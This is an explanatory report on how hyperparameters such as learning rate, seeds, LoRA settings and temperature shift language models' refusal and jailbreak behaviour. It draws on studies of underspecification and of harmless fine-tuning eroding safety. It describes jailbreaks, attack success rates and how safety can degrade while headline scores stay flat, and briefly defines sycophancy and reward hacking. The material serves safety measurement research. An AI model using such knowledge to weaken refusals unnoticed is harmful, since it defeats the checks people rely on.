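# How Ordinary Training and Sampling Settings Change a Model's Safety Behaviour

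## The settings, the scores and the behaviour at issue

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), a program picks a token according to those probabilities, and the two steps repeat until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts automatically. But developers decide how far the weights move at each adjustment, which texts the model sees and in what proportions, when to stop training, and how to pick tokens from the finished model. These choices are called *hyperparameters*, or settings, and developers mostly make them by trying a few options and keeping whichever scores best.

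That score, the *headline metric*, normally measures some form of competence, such as prediction error, benchmark accuracy or reward on a task. It gives little direct information about *safety properties*, such as whether the model refuses to help with a poisoning, answers honestly, tells users what they want to hear (sycophancy) or collects reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring (reward hacking). These properties can vary freely when a developer tunes only on the headline metric.

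*On the Effect of Hyperparameters in Language Modeling for Computational Linguistics* (Ning, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated three earlier studies of what language models learn about language, varying the settings within a practical range. Some of the qualitative conclusions changed, and in places the ranking of the models reversed. The studies were about linguistic ability, not safety, but the result shows that researchers can easily mistake an effect of the settings for a property of the model.

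### From raw text to an assistant

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. It is an unusually complete example because the data, code and settings of every training stage are public. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model predicts the next token of web pages, academic papers and computer code. Training lowers the *loss*, which is the penalty for predicting badly. Olmo 3 then goes through a shorter stage, *midtraining*, on selected mathematics, code and question-answering data, followed by further training on long documents.

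The pretrained model continues text well but makes a poor assistant, so it then goes through *post-training*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the classic sequence. First, in *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate good answers to prompts. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher predicted rewards. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. This report calls both methods *preference training*.

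Olmo 3 is trained with DPO, and its final stage is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check much of the work, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. In this stage, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

Most refusal behaviour enters during post-training, and from a small part of the data. Of the roughly 2.8 million prompts left after filtering for the supervised stage of Olmo 3's reasoning model, about 90,000 came from three collections about requests a model should decline or handle with care. The main settings for the 7-billion-parameter version of that model were these:

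| Stage | Material | Peak learning rate | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 million tokens |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 million tokens |
| Long documents | 50 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 million tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.4 billion tokens | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 million tokens |
| Preference training | 150,000 answer pairs | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 128 pairs |
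| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 prompts, 8 answers each |

Few of these values come from theory. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different values. For the supervised stage of the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, they tried four learning rates in parallel and kept a version that averages the weights from two of those runs.

### What the settings do

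Each training step takes a batch of examples, computes how a small change in the weights would alter the loss on them, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_\theta \, \ell(x_i;\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $\ell(x_i;\theta_t)$ is the loss on example $x_i$, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The *learning rate* $\eta$ sets the length of the step. The *batch size* $B$ is the number of examples averaged in one step; a larger batch gives a less noisy direction but fewer steps from the same data. Optimizers such as AdamW rescale the gradient first, but both settings have the same roles.

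The learning rate usually follows a schedule. For the smaller model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it rises to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps, stays there for most of the 32 trillion training tokens, and ends at a tenth of that value. The batch size grows to 75.5 million tokens during training.

An *epoch* is one pass through the training set. Fine-tuning on a small set often takes several epochs. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), on a model for European Portuguese, for example, reports about 4.25 for the supervised stage. The *data mixture* is the share of the training set that comes from each source. AMALIA's 478,000 preference pairs came from general, mathematical and instruction-following collections and three safety collections.

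Preference training has its own setting, $\beta$, which controls how strongly a *KL penalty* keeps the model close to a reference model, usually the model as it was before preference training. AMALIA used 0.1 and Olmo 3 used 5. The two values are not comparable because Olmo 3's formula divides by the length of the answer.

Developers who adapt an existing model often cannot afford to update all its weights. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $P$ and $Q$, whose product it adds:

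$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,PQ$$

The *rank* $r$ is the shared inner dimension of the thin matrices and limits how complicated the change can be. The *scaling* value $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 32 means training 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used $r = 32$ and $\alpha = 64$, so they multiplied the product of the thin matrices by $\alpha/r = 2$.

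The *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's runs, it set the starting values of one LoRA matrix and the order of the data. There is no reason to expect one seed to do better than another, so changing the seed is a natural control.

*Temperature*, written $T$, applies when the model generates text. If the network gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the program picks it with probability

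$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two opening tokens are possible, and at $T = 1$ the token that begins a refusal has a 90 per cent chance of being chosen. That chance rises to about 99 per cent at $T = 0.5$ and falls to about 81 per cent at $T = 1.5$. At temperature zero the program always takes the most likely token. Another setting, *top-p*, restricts the choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

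### Turning behaviour into a number

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) is a typical test of refusal. It has 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories such as fraud and self-harm. The tester samples an answer to each request and labels it a fulfilment or a refusal. The label depends on the answer's content rather than its tone, so an answer that apologizes and then gives the instructions is a fulfilment, while one that says "Sure" but offers nothing useful is a refusal. The *refusal rate* is the share of requests refused. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer, so under this labelling the two rates add up to one.

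Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, supply a notation that makes the ingredients explicit. With one answer per prompt, the rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(P_i;\phi);\,P_i\big)$$

where $L(P_i;\phi)$ is the system's answer to prompt $P_i$ under configuration $\phi$, which includes the temperature, and the judge $J$ returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. They argue that two such rates support a comparison only if they estimate comparable quantities and both measure them validly. A study of settings therefore has to hold the prompts and the judge fixed.

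The judge may be a keyword rule that looks for phrases like "I cannot", or another language model. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses a judge model at temperature 0, with instructions to count an answer as compliance even if it includes warnings, and as refusal if it only lectures or deflects.

The choice of judge makes a large difference to the measured compliance rate. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares judges against human labels on 200 answers, 94 of them refusals. A keyword rule based on a list of 31 phrases missed 41 of the refusals, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language. The paper's published error rates imply that this rule would put compliance at about 72 per cent, compared with 53 per cent from the human labels and 50 per cent from the fine-tuned SORRY-Bench judge. If fine-tuning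 changed only how a model phrases its refusals, scoring with a keyword rule would therefore wrongly show a loss of safety.

Measured safety also depends on the prompts. Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model's score rose from 87.7 to 94.9 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but fell from 80.9 to 69.1 on the harmful part of WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise the request. Higher scores are safer on both, so reporting only one would give a misleading account of how post-training affected safety.

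### How far can safety move while the score stays flat?

Write $h$ for a full choice of settings, $M(h)$ for the headline metric it gives and $S(h)$ for a safety property, each averaged over seeds. Let $h_0$ be the settings a developer starts from. The question is how large

$$|S(h) - S(h_0)| \quad \text{can become while} \quad |M(h) - M(h_0)| \le \varepsilon$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest change in the headline metric that still counts as no change, and a metric that stays within it is *flat*. A developer cannot pick $\varepsilon$ by taste, because the same settings give different scores on different runs. In this invented example, each cell holds benchmark accuracy and then refusal rate, both in per cent:

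| Run | A (starting point) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 71.2 / 91 | 70.1 / 79 | 70.3 / 86 | 66.0 / 80 |
| Seed 2 | 69.8 / 94 | 70.9 / 76 | 71.1 / 93 | 65.2 / 77 |
| Seed 3 | 70.6 / 88 | 69.9 / 82 | 70.2 / 91 | 65.9 / 83 |
| Seed 4 | 70.4 / 91 | 70.7 / 79 | 70.0 / 90 | 65.3 / 80 |
| Mean | 70.5 / 91 | 70.4 / 79 | 70.4 / 90 | 65.6 / 80 |

Setting A's results alone vary by 1.4 points of accuracy and six points of refusal. Given that spread, B does not change accuracy and C does not differ from A at all. A developer with only the first row would wrongly conclude that B lowers accuracy by a point and that C makes the model less safe.

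Real runs can be much noisier. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained one configuration with three seeds, accuracy was 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That gap was larger than every effect of data and recipe they had been interpreting, and the control overturned five conclusions they had already written down. Yet the median length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words across the same runs. Run-to-run variation depends on what is being measured, so a tolerance set for accuracy cannot also be used for refusal.

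Other headline metrics vary less between repeated runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports averages over ten benchmarks of 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 from three repeats, although these repeated only the last tenth of training and probably understate the variation between full runs. *ReScraper* (2026) uses five full pretraining runs on each of two text collections. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations near 0.004. The worst run on the better collection beat the best run on the other, so the difference between the collections is credible.

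When repeating training runs would take too much compute, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) offer a partial substitute in *Signal and Noise*. They trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between the last checkpoints (saved copies) of a single run also tended to vary more across runs. Comparing checkpoints therefore identifies noisy benchmarks with little compute, but a correlation across benchmarks does not by itself give the right $\varepsilon$ for one of them.

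A score can also look flat because the metric is noisy. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, as in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs, a setting could do real damage to accuracy and still appear to have no effect. A finding that safety changed while the score did not is stronger when the metric is sensitive enough to show a change.

### Three cases to keep apart

Setting D in the invented table changes both safety and the headline score. If both fall, a developer doing ordinary tuning will reject the setting and avoid the less safe model by luck. If the score rises while refusals fall, the developer will tend to choose the less safe model, but anyone who checks what was lost in exchange for the higher score can find the trade-off.

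Setting B changes only the model's safety behaviour. Its headline score is the same as A's, so only a direct test of refusal will reveal the difference. Such pairs can exist because of *underspecification*, which means that a training procedure can produce many models with equal test scores but different behaviour elsewhere.

The difference under setting C is no larger than chance variation. The first run appears to show a five-point loss of safety, but nearly all of it disappears with three more runs. The number of runs and prompts a developer needs depends on the size of the change they want to detect.

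In published results, a setting's effect can be hard to separate from chance variation. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two harmless instruction sets, with five seeds for each combination, and tested them on the SORRY-Bench prompts. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 when only the seed changed. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average share for the Llama-based models, and the consistent direction suggests a real effect. But the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a study with one run at each temperature could have found a decrease, and could not have distinguished the effect from chance.

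Fine-tuning raised the fulfilment rate well above that of the original models in every combination, which the seed is unlikely to explain. But Fraser and colleagues didn't also track a headline metric, so we can't tell from their data whether safety changed alone or together with that metric.

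## Why models with equal scores can behave differently

Training selects a model by its score on data similar to the training data. Usually many other models would have scored about as well, and nothing in the procedure chooses between them. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued that this is a key reason why models that pass their tests misbehave in use. They studied image classifiers, medical predictors and early language models rather than chat assistants, but the argument applies to any behaviour that the score does not measure.

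### One score, many models

D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification through the set of predictors that a procedure could return with similar average loss. With the tolerance $\varepsilon$ made explicit, the set is

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f : R(f) \le R_{\min} + \varepsilon \,\}$$

where $R(f)$ is the expected loss of predictor $f$ on data like the training data, and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest loss the procedure can reach. Trouble starts when members of this set behave differently on other kinds of input. The procedure then returns one of them more or less arbitrarily, even if the set contains a model that behaves exactly as its developers want.

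Epidemic forecasting is a simple example. In the standard model, an infected person passes the disease on at a rate of $\beta$ per day and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. Setting $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ gives a growth rate of 0.2, as does setting $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$, and the two curves are the same for the first weeks. But the ten-day illness peaks with about 30 per cent of the population infected at once, and the two-day illness with under 5 per cent. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the fitting program's starting value for $D$, which has nothing to do with the disease.

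Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which the training data reward the wrong behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Ink does predict cancer in those photographs, so a model that ignores it scores worse, and every retrained copy will probably share the flaw. When the training procedure is underspecified, retraining with a new seed can remove or introduce a flaw without changing the score.

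To look for such differences, the researchers retrain a model several times, changing only something arbitrary such as the seed, and check that the scores agree. They then run *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to expose behaviour that the ordinary test does not measure. They may compare accuracy across groups of patients, degrade the inputs, or alter one detail of an input to see whether the output changes. A refusal benchmark can serve as a stress test for an assistant whose developers tune it on coding and mathematics.

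In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, each with a different random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The test has 50,000 images, so if each copy's mistakes were independent from image to image, the standard deviation of the pixelated scores would have been at most 0.2 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images also did not usefully predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. How much models with similar scores differ depends on the behaviour being tested. Other distortions caused much less variation than pixelation, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points for images with altered brightness.

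A larger classifier, pretrained on 300 million images, performed much better on distorted images, but its results still varied between fine-tuning runs. Across 30 runs, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test.

Another of their experiments measured gender stereotyping, which is closer to a safety property. The team pretrained BERT, an early language model with 340 million parameters, from five random seeds, then fine-tuned each result with 20 seeds to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did this about equally well, and their ratings correlated with human ones at between 0.87 and 0.90. The team then had each model compare sentences like "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a woman and about a man, and measured how closely its associations followed the actual share of women in each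 profession. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. It was only weakly related to the models' scores on the similarity task (a rank correlation of 0.21, with a confidence interval reaching down to zero), so a model did not need strong stereotypes to be accurate.

Some behaviours are more closely related to the score than others. When the researchers fine-tuned the same BERT models to judge whether one sentence implies another, accuracy on misspelled sentences had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with ordinary accuracy, while accuracy on most other stress tests was nearly unrelated to it.

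### How much room a flat score leaves

Changing the seed picks a model at random from those with equal scores. Someone who adjusts settings deliberately could find models whose behaviour differs more, and we can use simple geometry to work out how much more.

Treat a choice of settings $h$ as a point, with each setting measured on a comparable scale, and treat a small change as an arrow $\delta$ of length $r$. The gradient $\nabla M$ points in the direction in which the headline metric rises fastest, and $\nabla S$ in the direction in which the safety property does. For small changes,

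$$\Delta M \approx \nabla M \cdot \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta S \approx \nabla S \cdot \delta$$

The headline metric stays flat to first order when $\delta$ is at right angles to $\nabla M$. Let $\psi$ be the angle between the two gradients. We can split $\nabla S$ into a part along $\nabla M$, of length $\lVert\nabla S\rVert\cos\psi$, and a part at right angles to it, of length $\lVert\nabla S\rVert\sin\psi$. Moving along $\delta$ gets nothing from the part along $\nabla M$ but can get the full benefit of the other. The largest change in safety at a flat score is therefore

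$$|\Delta S|_{\max} = r\,\lVert\nabla S\rVert\,\sin\psi$$

Without any constraint on the score it would be $r\,\lVert\nabla S\rVert$, so $\sin\psi$ is the share of the effect that remains:

| Angle between the gradients | Cosine | Share of the safety effect that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 100% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 87% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 50% |
| 10° | 0.98 | 17% |

The share of the effect that is still available falls slowly as the angle between the two gradients shrinks. At 60 degrees the gradients agree substantially, but 87 per cent of the effect is still available. Removing nine tenths of it would require an angle below about 6 degrees. A headline metric that is only correlated with safety therefore gives little protection against someone who holds the metric fixed and changes everything else.

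The number of settings also matters. Changing a single setting normally changes the score, but a dozen settings can be changed together in many independent ways that keep the score the same. Each extra metric the developer tracks rules out at most one of these ways.

The formula understates the room at the point where developers usually stop. Once they have tuned the settings until the score is at its peak, $\nabla M$ is zero and every direction is flat to first order. Only curvature then limits the change. If moving a distance $r$ costs $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa r^2$ of the score, a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ allows $r = \sqrt{2\varepsilon/\kappa}$, and a safety property that changes at rate $s$ in that direction can move by

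$$|\Delta S| \approx s\,\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\kappa}$$

The possible change in safety scales with the square root of the tolerance, so a developer who wants to halve that change has to quarter the tolerance. If noise in the average score sets the tolerance, quartering it takes sixteen times as many runs.

The same reasoning applies to a model's weights, which have billions of coordinates instead of a dozen, and researchers have measured some of the angles there. *NeuronGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for fine-tuning, reports that the gradients of the user's task and of safety pointed in opposing directions in a large fraction of training steps. In those steps, an update that helps the task immediately harms safety. When the gradients conflict, the proposed method uses the split described above to subtract from one of them the component that opposes the other.

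However, angles in such large spaces are easy to misread because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports cosines of about 0.006 between training gradients and the direction from an aligned model's weights back to its pretrained weights, even where the two were significantly related. The task and safety gradients are a different pair of directions, but if they were equally close to perpendicular, $\sin\psi$ would be almost exactly 1, and almost the whole safety effect could occur without changing the score.

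Both of the open models that Fraser and colleagues tested became less safe after fine-tuning on either instruction set, even though the data was harmless. A right angle would suggest a different result, because a small step that improves the task would then leave safety unchanged, so fine-tuning on harmless data should be harmless. GPT-4o-mini, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, became safer, and they suspect that OpenAI had built safeguards into the service.

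### Where the straight-line picture fails

Gradients describe the effects of small changes in continuous quantities. Doubling the learning rate is a large change, and a seed or a choice of optimizer isn't continuous, so it has no gradient. At temperature zero, even a tiny change in the weights can turn a refusal into compliance if it changes which opening token is most probable.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an account of why the straight-line prediction fails for fine-tuning. They first work out what would happen if fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction. The expected harm would depend on how sensitive safety is on average over all directions, and this is tiny if only a few directions out of billions matter. Real training does not move in a random direction, nor in a straight line. If $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning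 loss at the starting weights $\theta^*$, then after training for a time $t$ (roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps) the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

The term in $t$ may have no component in the safety-sensitive directions. The term in $t^2$ describes how the path bends as the gradient changes, and it can point straight into those directions. Displacement in them then grows with $t^2$. Harm grows with the square of that displacement, so it grows with $t^4$, and doubling the training time multiplies it by sixteen.

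The result is a lower bound for the early part of training, and it holds only under strong conditions. Safety must be sensitive to only a few directions, the fine-tuning gradient must start nearly perpendicular to them, and the curvature must bend the path towards them. Springer and colleagues also assume that the starting model is already optimal for the safety behaviour, so $\nabla S$ is zero and the sine formula predicts no change in safety. The whole effect therefore comes from terms the formula leaves out.

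They tested parts of this on models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. Safety was concentrated in a few directions in weight space. In full fine-tuning, the datasets that made models most harmful usually also moved the weights furthest along those directions. One exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions, selected because its gradients resembled those of harmful data. With LoRA, there was no clear relation. They did not measure the bending term directly because it took too much computation, so the experiments support the idea of a few sensitive directions better than they support the fourth-power law.

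Even the existence of directions specific to safety is disputed. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched for them in five models of up to 7 billion parameters. They took the difference in weights between a base model and its aligned version, extracted the strongest directions in it, and restricted later fine-tuning to those directions. Compared with fine-tuning along random directions, this produced a larger gain in mathematics score when they trained on mathematics and a larger increase in harmfulness when they trained on harmful answers. When they instead removed these directions from a model fine-tuned on mathematics with 20 per cent harmful examples mixed in, the mathematics score and harmfulness fell together.

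So the directions that matter most for safety also seem to matter a lot for capability, and many changes that affect one will affect the other. Safety therefore seems to change alone less often than the near-perpendicular angles suggest. It still could, because two gradients can share a large component and be 60 degrees apart.

### Equal loss, unequal fine-tuning

The geometry determines what share of an effect remains when the score does not change, but only experiments can show how large the effect is. The simplest experiments change only the random seed.

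In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their initial weights and data order. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Cities were identified by code and their coordinates were never given, so a model had to infer the map from the statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to calculate angles between lines that join cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from outside them, while the test examples combined cities from both.

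The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5 per cent band, but accuracy on the combined examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Most models, 216 in all, scored no higher than 0.205, which the researchers count as no real generalization, and only 15 reached 0.30. Models with lower loss did somewhat better on the whole (a correlation of −0.41), but a developer who kept the 27 models with the lowest loss would have kept only two of those 15. Accuracy on new examples of the familiar kind was no better for identifying them. Its median was 0.89, and models that failed on the combined examples did as well on it as the others.

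Losses within a 5 per cent band can still differ slightly, so Yang and Park also matched them more tightly. They fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the checkpoint where held-out loss first reached 0.960 ± 0.005. Accuracy still ranged from 0.078 to 0.453.

The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining run. With 43 randomly chosen pretraining runs and ten fine-tuning seeds for each, the pretraining run explained 74 per cent of the variance in accuracy. A smaller grid of seven runs gave 90 per cent, but that figure is inflated because the grid deliberately included very good and very bad runs. Neither the initial weights nor the data order explained the outcome by itself. When the researchers combined the initial weights of ten runs with the data orders of the others, a run's original result did not predict how well its initial weights or data order would do in a new combination.

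The models differed in their internal map of the cities. Yang and Park trained two poor models to match the internal activations of a good one, and their accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to match the good model's *output* probabilities instead left accuracy at 0.07, although the outputs came to agree more closely. Models can therefore produce very similar text and still respond differently to the same further training, which a headline metric that depends only on outputs will not detect.

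These results come from tiny models and a synthetic world, and they concern generalization, not safety. Yang and Park repeated the transfer experiment on Pythia, a family of small public language models. Copying a strong run's deep-layer activations into a weak 160-million-parameter run raised its accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40 on questions that combine two separately learned facts. This supports the mechanism in real text models, but the sevenfold range is not an estimate of how much refusal varies.

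### Which prompts break a model, and how often

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how models refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in wording meant to get past a model's safety training. The team started with 75 public 1-billion-parameter models, pretrained on 25 data mixtures with three seeds each. They made two safety-trained versions of each, which differed only in the order of the safety-training examples, for a total of 150 models. Each of the 150 answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times at temperature 1, and a judge model labelled every answer as a refusal or not.

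We can use these labels to compare both how often models fail to refuse and which prompts they fail on. Suppose model A fails to refuse three prompts 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the time. Model B, with rates of 30, 60 and 90 per cent, is weakest on the same prompts but fails more often. Model C, with rates of 80, 50 and 20 per cent, fails as often as A overall, but it is weakest on the prompt A refuses most. A single attack success rate would distinguish A from B but not from C.

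To compare *which* prompts break two models, Chang and colleagues correlated their rates prompt by prompt, with a correction for the noise that comes from having only 20 answers:

| How the two models are related | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different post-training seed | 0.984 |
| Same data mixture, different pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Different data mixture and pretraining run | 0.779 |

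Almost all the loss of agreement comes with the new pretraining run, and changing the data as well adds little. The order of these effects was the same in all 25 mixtures. This complicates safety testing. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on a model was still the best in 67 per cent of comparisons after a new post-training seed, but in only 27 per cent after a new pretraining run.

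A correlation of 0.811 is still high, and the models tend to fail on the same prompts. Chang and colleagues took the 10 per cent of prompts that a given model most often failed to refuse. A model from another pretraining run on the same data failed to refuse those prompts about 93 per cent as often.

The data mixture explained 49 per cent of the variance in the average rate at which models break, the pretraining run within a mixture 32 per cent, and the post-training seed 19 per cent. All three estimates are imprecise; the interval for the data mixture's share runs from 12 to 70 per cent. The post-training seed has some influence on how often a model breaks, but hardly any on which prompts break it.

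The rates differ by a few percentage points. A single model's rate was typically 3.4 points from the average for its data mixture, which is about as much as the mixtures' averages differed from each other. So when the researchers compared two mixtures using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23 per cent of the time.

Reusing a pretraining run's seed did little to make the resulting models more alike. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice with its original seed, starting from identical weights and using the same data order. Models built on these copies correlated with each other and with the original at 0.844, barely above the 0.811 for a different seed. Parallel calculations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable, and the tiny differences evidently grow during training until each model has its own weak spots. Chang and colleagues also cite a finding that branches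 of one pretraining run refuse differently after identical post-training, even when they differ only in the last 1 per cent of tokens.

The judge model counted too many answers as non-refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53 per cent, which an audit lowered to 28 per cent. The judge probably did not create the pattern, since two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written them, and found the same ordering. The lack of capability scores in the main results is a bigger limitation. Models trained on the same data with the same settings are likely to score alike, but without the scores, the experiment cannot show that refusal changed while the headline metric stayed flat. The experiment also included only models with up to 1 billion parameters.

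The fine-tuning seed also affects the compliance rate. The range of 0.73 to 0.82 in Fraser and colleagues' results, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440, came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after four epochs on Dolly, a collection of ordinary questions and answers. Some of that difference may come from sampling, because the answers were apparently generated at temperature 0.7, where the same model can refuse a request in one sample and comply in the next. If every request were an independent draw with a 78 per cent chance of compliance, the highest and lowest rates in five tests of one unchanged model would differ by 4.6 percentage points on average. The real figure is probably lower, because many prompts get the same verdict every time. Sampling could therefore explain up to half the gap, and perhaps more, because this was the most extreme of many combinations.

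### The case for stability

Other researchers have found pretraining to be fairly predictable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs of Pythia, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs went through the same phases at about the same times and generally ended with similar benchmark accuracy. Tests of how well the models' internal activations encode grammar, names and sentiment also gave similar results across seeds. The only two outliers were runs at the largest size, and both had sudden jumps in training loss that a developer would have noticed.

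This is good evidence against the idea that a new seed produces a wholly different model. It is weaker evidence against underspecification, which requires the headline scores to agree. When van der Wal and colleagues compared individual answers instead of averages, agreement between seeds was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some of the disagreement must come from guessing, because these are weak models.

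Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, found something similar in a stronger model trained on narrower tasks. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with five random seeds on each of 13 standard tasks. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points, but any two runs disagreed on about 5 per cent of the answers. Neither study tested models that had learned to refuse.

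*PolyPythias* also poses a more direct challenge. Gender bias scores varied a good deal from seed to seed, as they had for D'Amour and colleagues, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small, unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences between the models. D'Amour and colleagues' results partly counter this explanation. Models from the same pretraining seed clustered together even after 20 separate fine-tunings, especially on a test of which person a pronoun refers to, and random measurement error would not produce that pattern. Chang and colleagues have stronger evidence of the same kind, because a model's refusal rates across the prompts identified its pretraining run out of 75 every time. But a stable difference on one set of test items may still be a quirk of those items. It takes a second, independent benchmark to show that one model is more biased, or less safe, in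 general.

Two studies also appear to disagree about internal representations because they measured different properties. Van der Wal and colleagues found that representations were similar across seeds, while Yang and Park identified them as what differs between models. Two models' activations can encode grammar equally well but organize facts differently, which can help or hinder a later task. Both studies included the same ten Pythia runs with 160 million parameters. None was an outlier by van der Wal and colleagues' criterion, but when Yang and Park fine-tuned all ten in the same way, accuracy on the two-fact questions ranged from 0.21 to 0.32. Some of that range may be chance, because they fine-tuned each model only once.

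## Learning rate and batch size in ordinary fine-tuning

A company that adapts a chat model to its own work has to choose a learning rate, a batch size and a number of epochs, and often copies them from a published recipe. Fine-tuning can make the model refuse fewer harmful requests even when every training example is harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, followed the official recipe for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned it for one epoch on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that got a fully harmful answer rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. With Dolly, another such collection, it rose from 0.6 to 12.1 per cent. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers.

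### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

The loss on such data has no term for refusal. Almost every prompt in Alpaca is paired with a helpful answer, so lowering the loss makes helpful openings more likely in general, and no example corrects the model when this tendency spreads to harmful requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports similar damage after fine-tuning Llama-2 and Mistral models on mathematics problems, sentiment classification and code. It treats the damage as *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones.

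The model may not have lost much of its safety training, though. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how each layer of a model scored possible opening words for its answer to a harmful prompt. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the scores for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but those for compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. Forcing the answer to begin with a fixed refusal phrase cut the attack success rate by 50 per cent without changing the weights.

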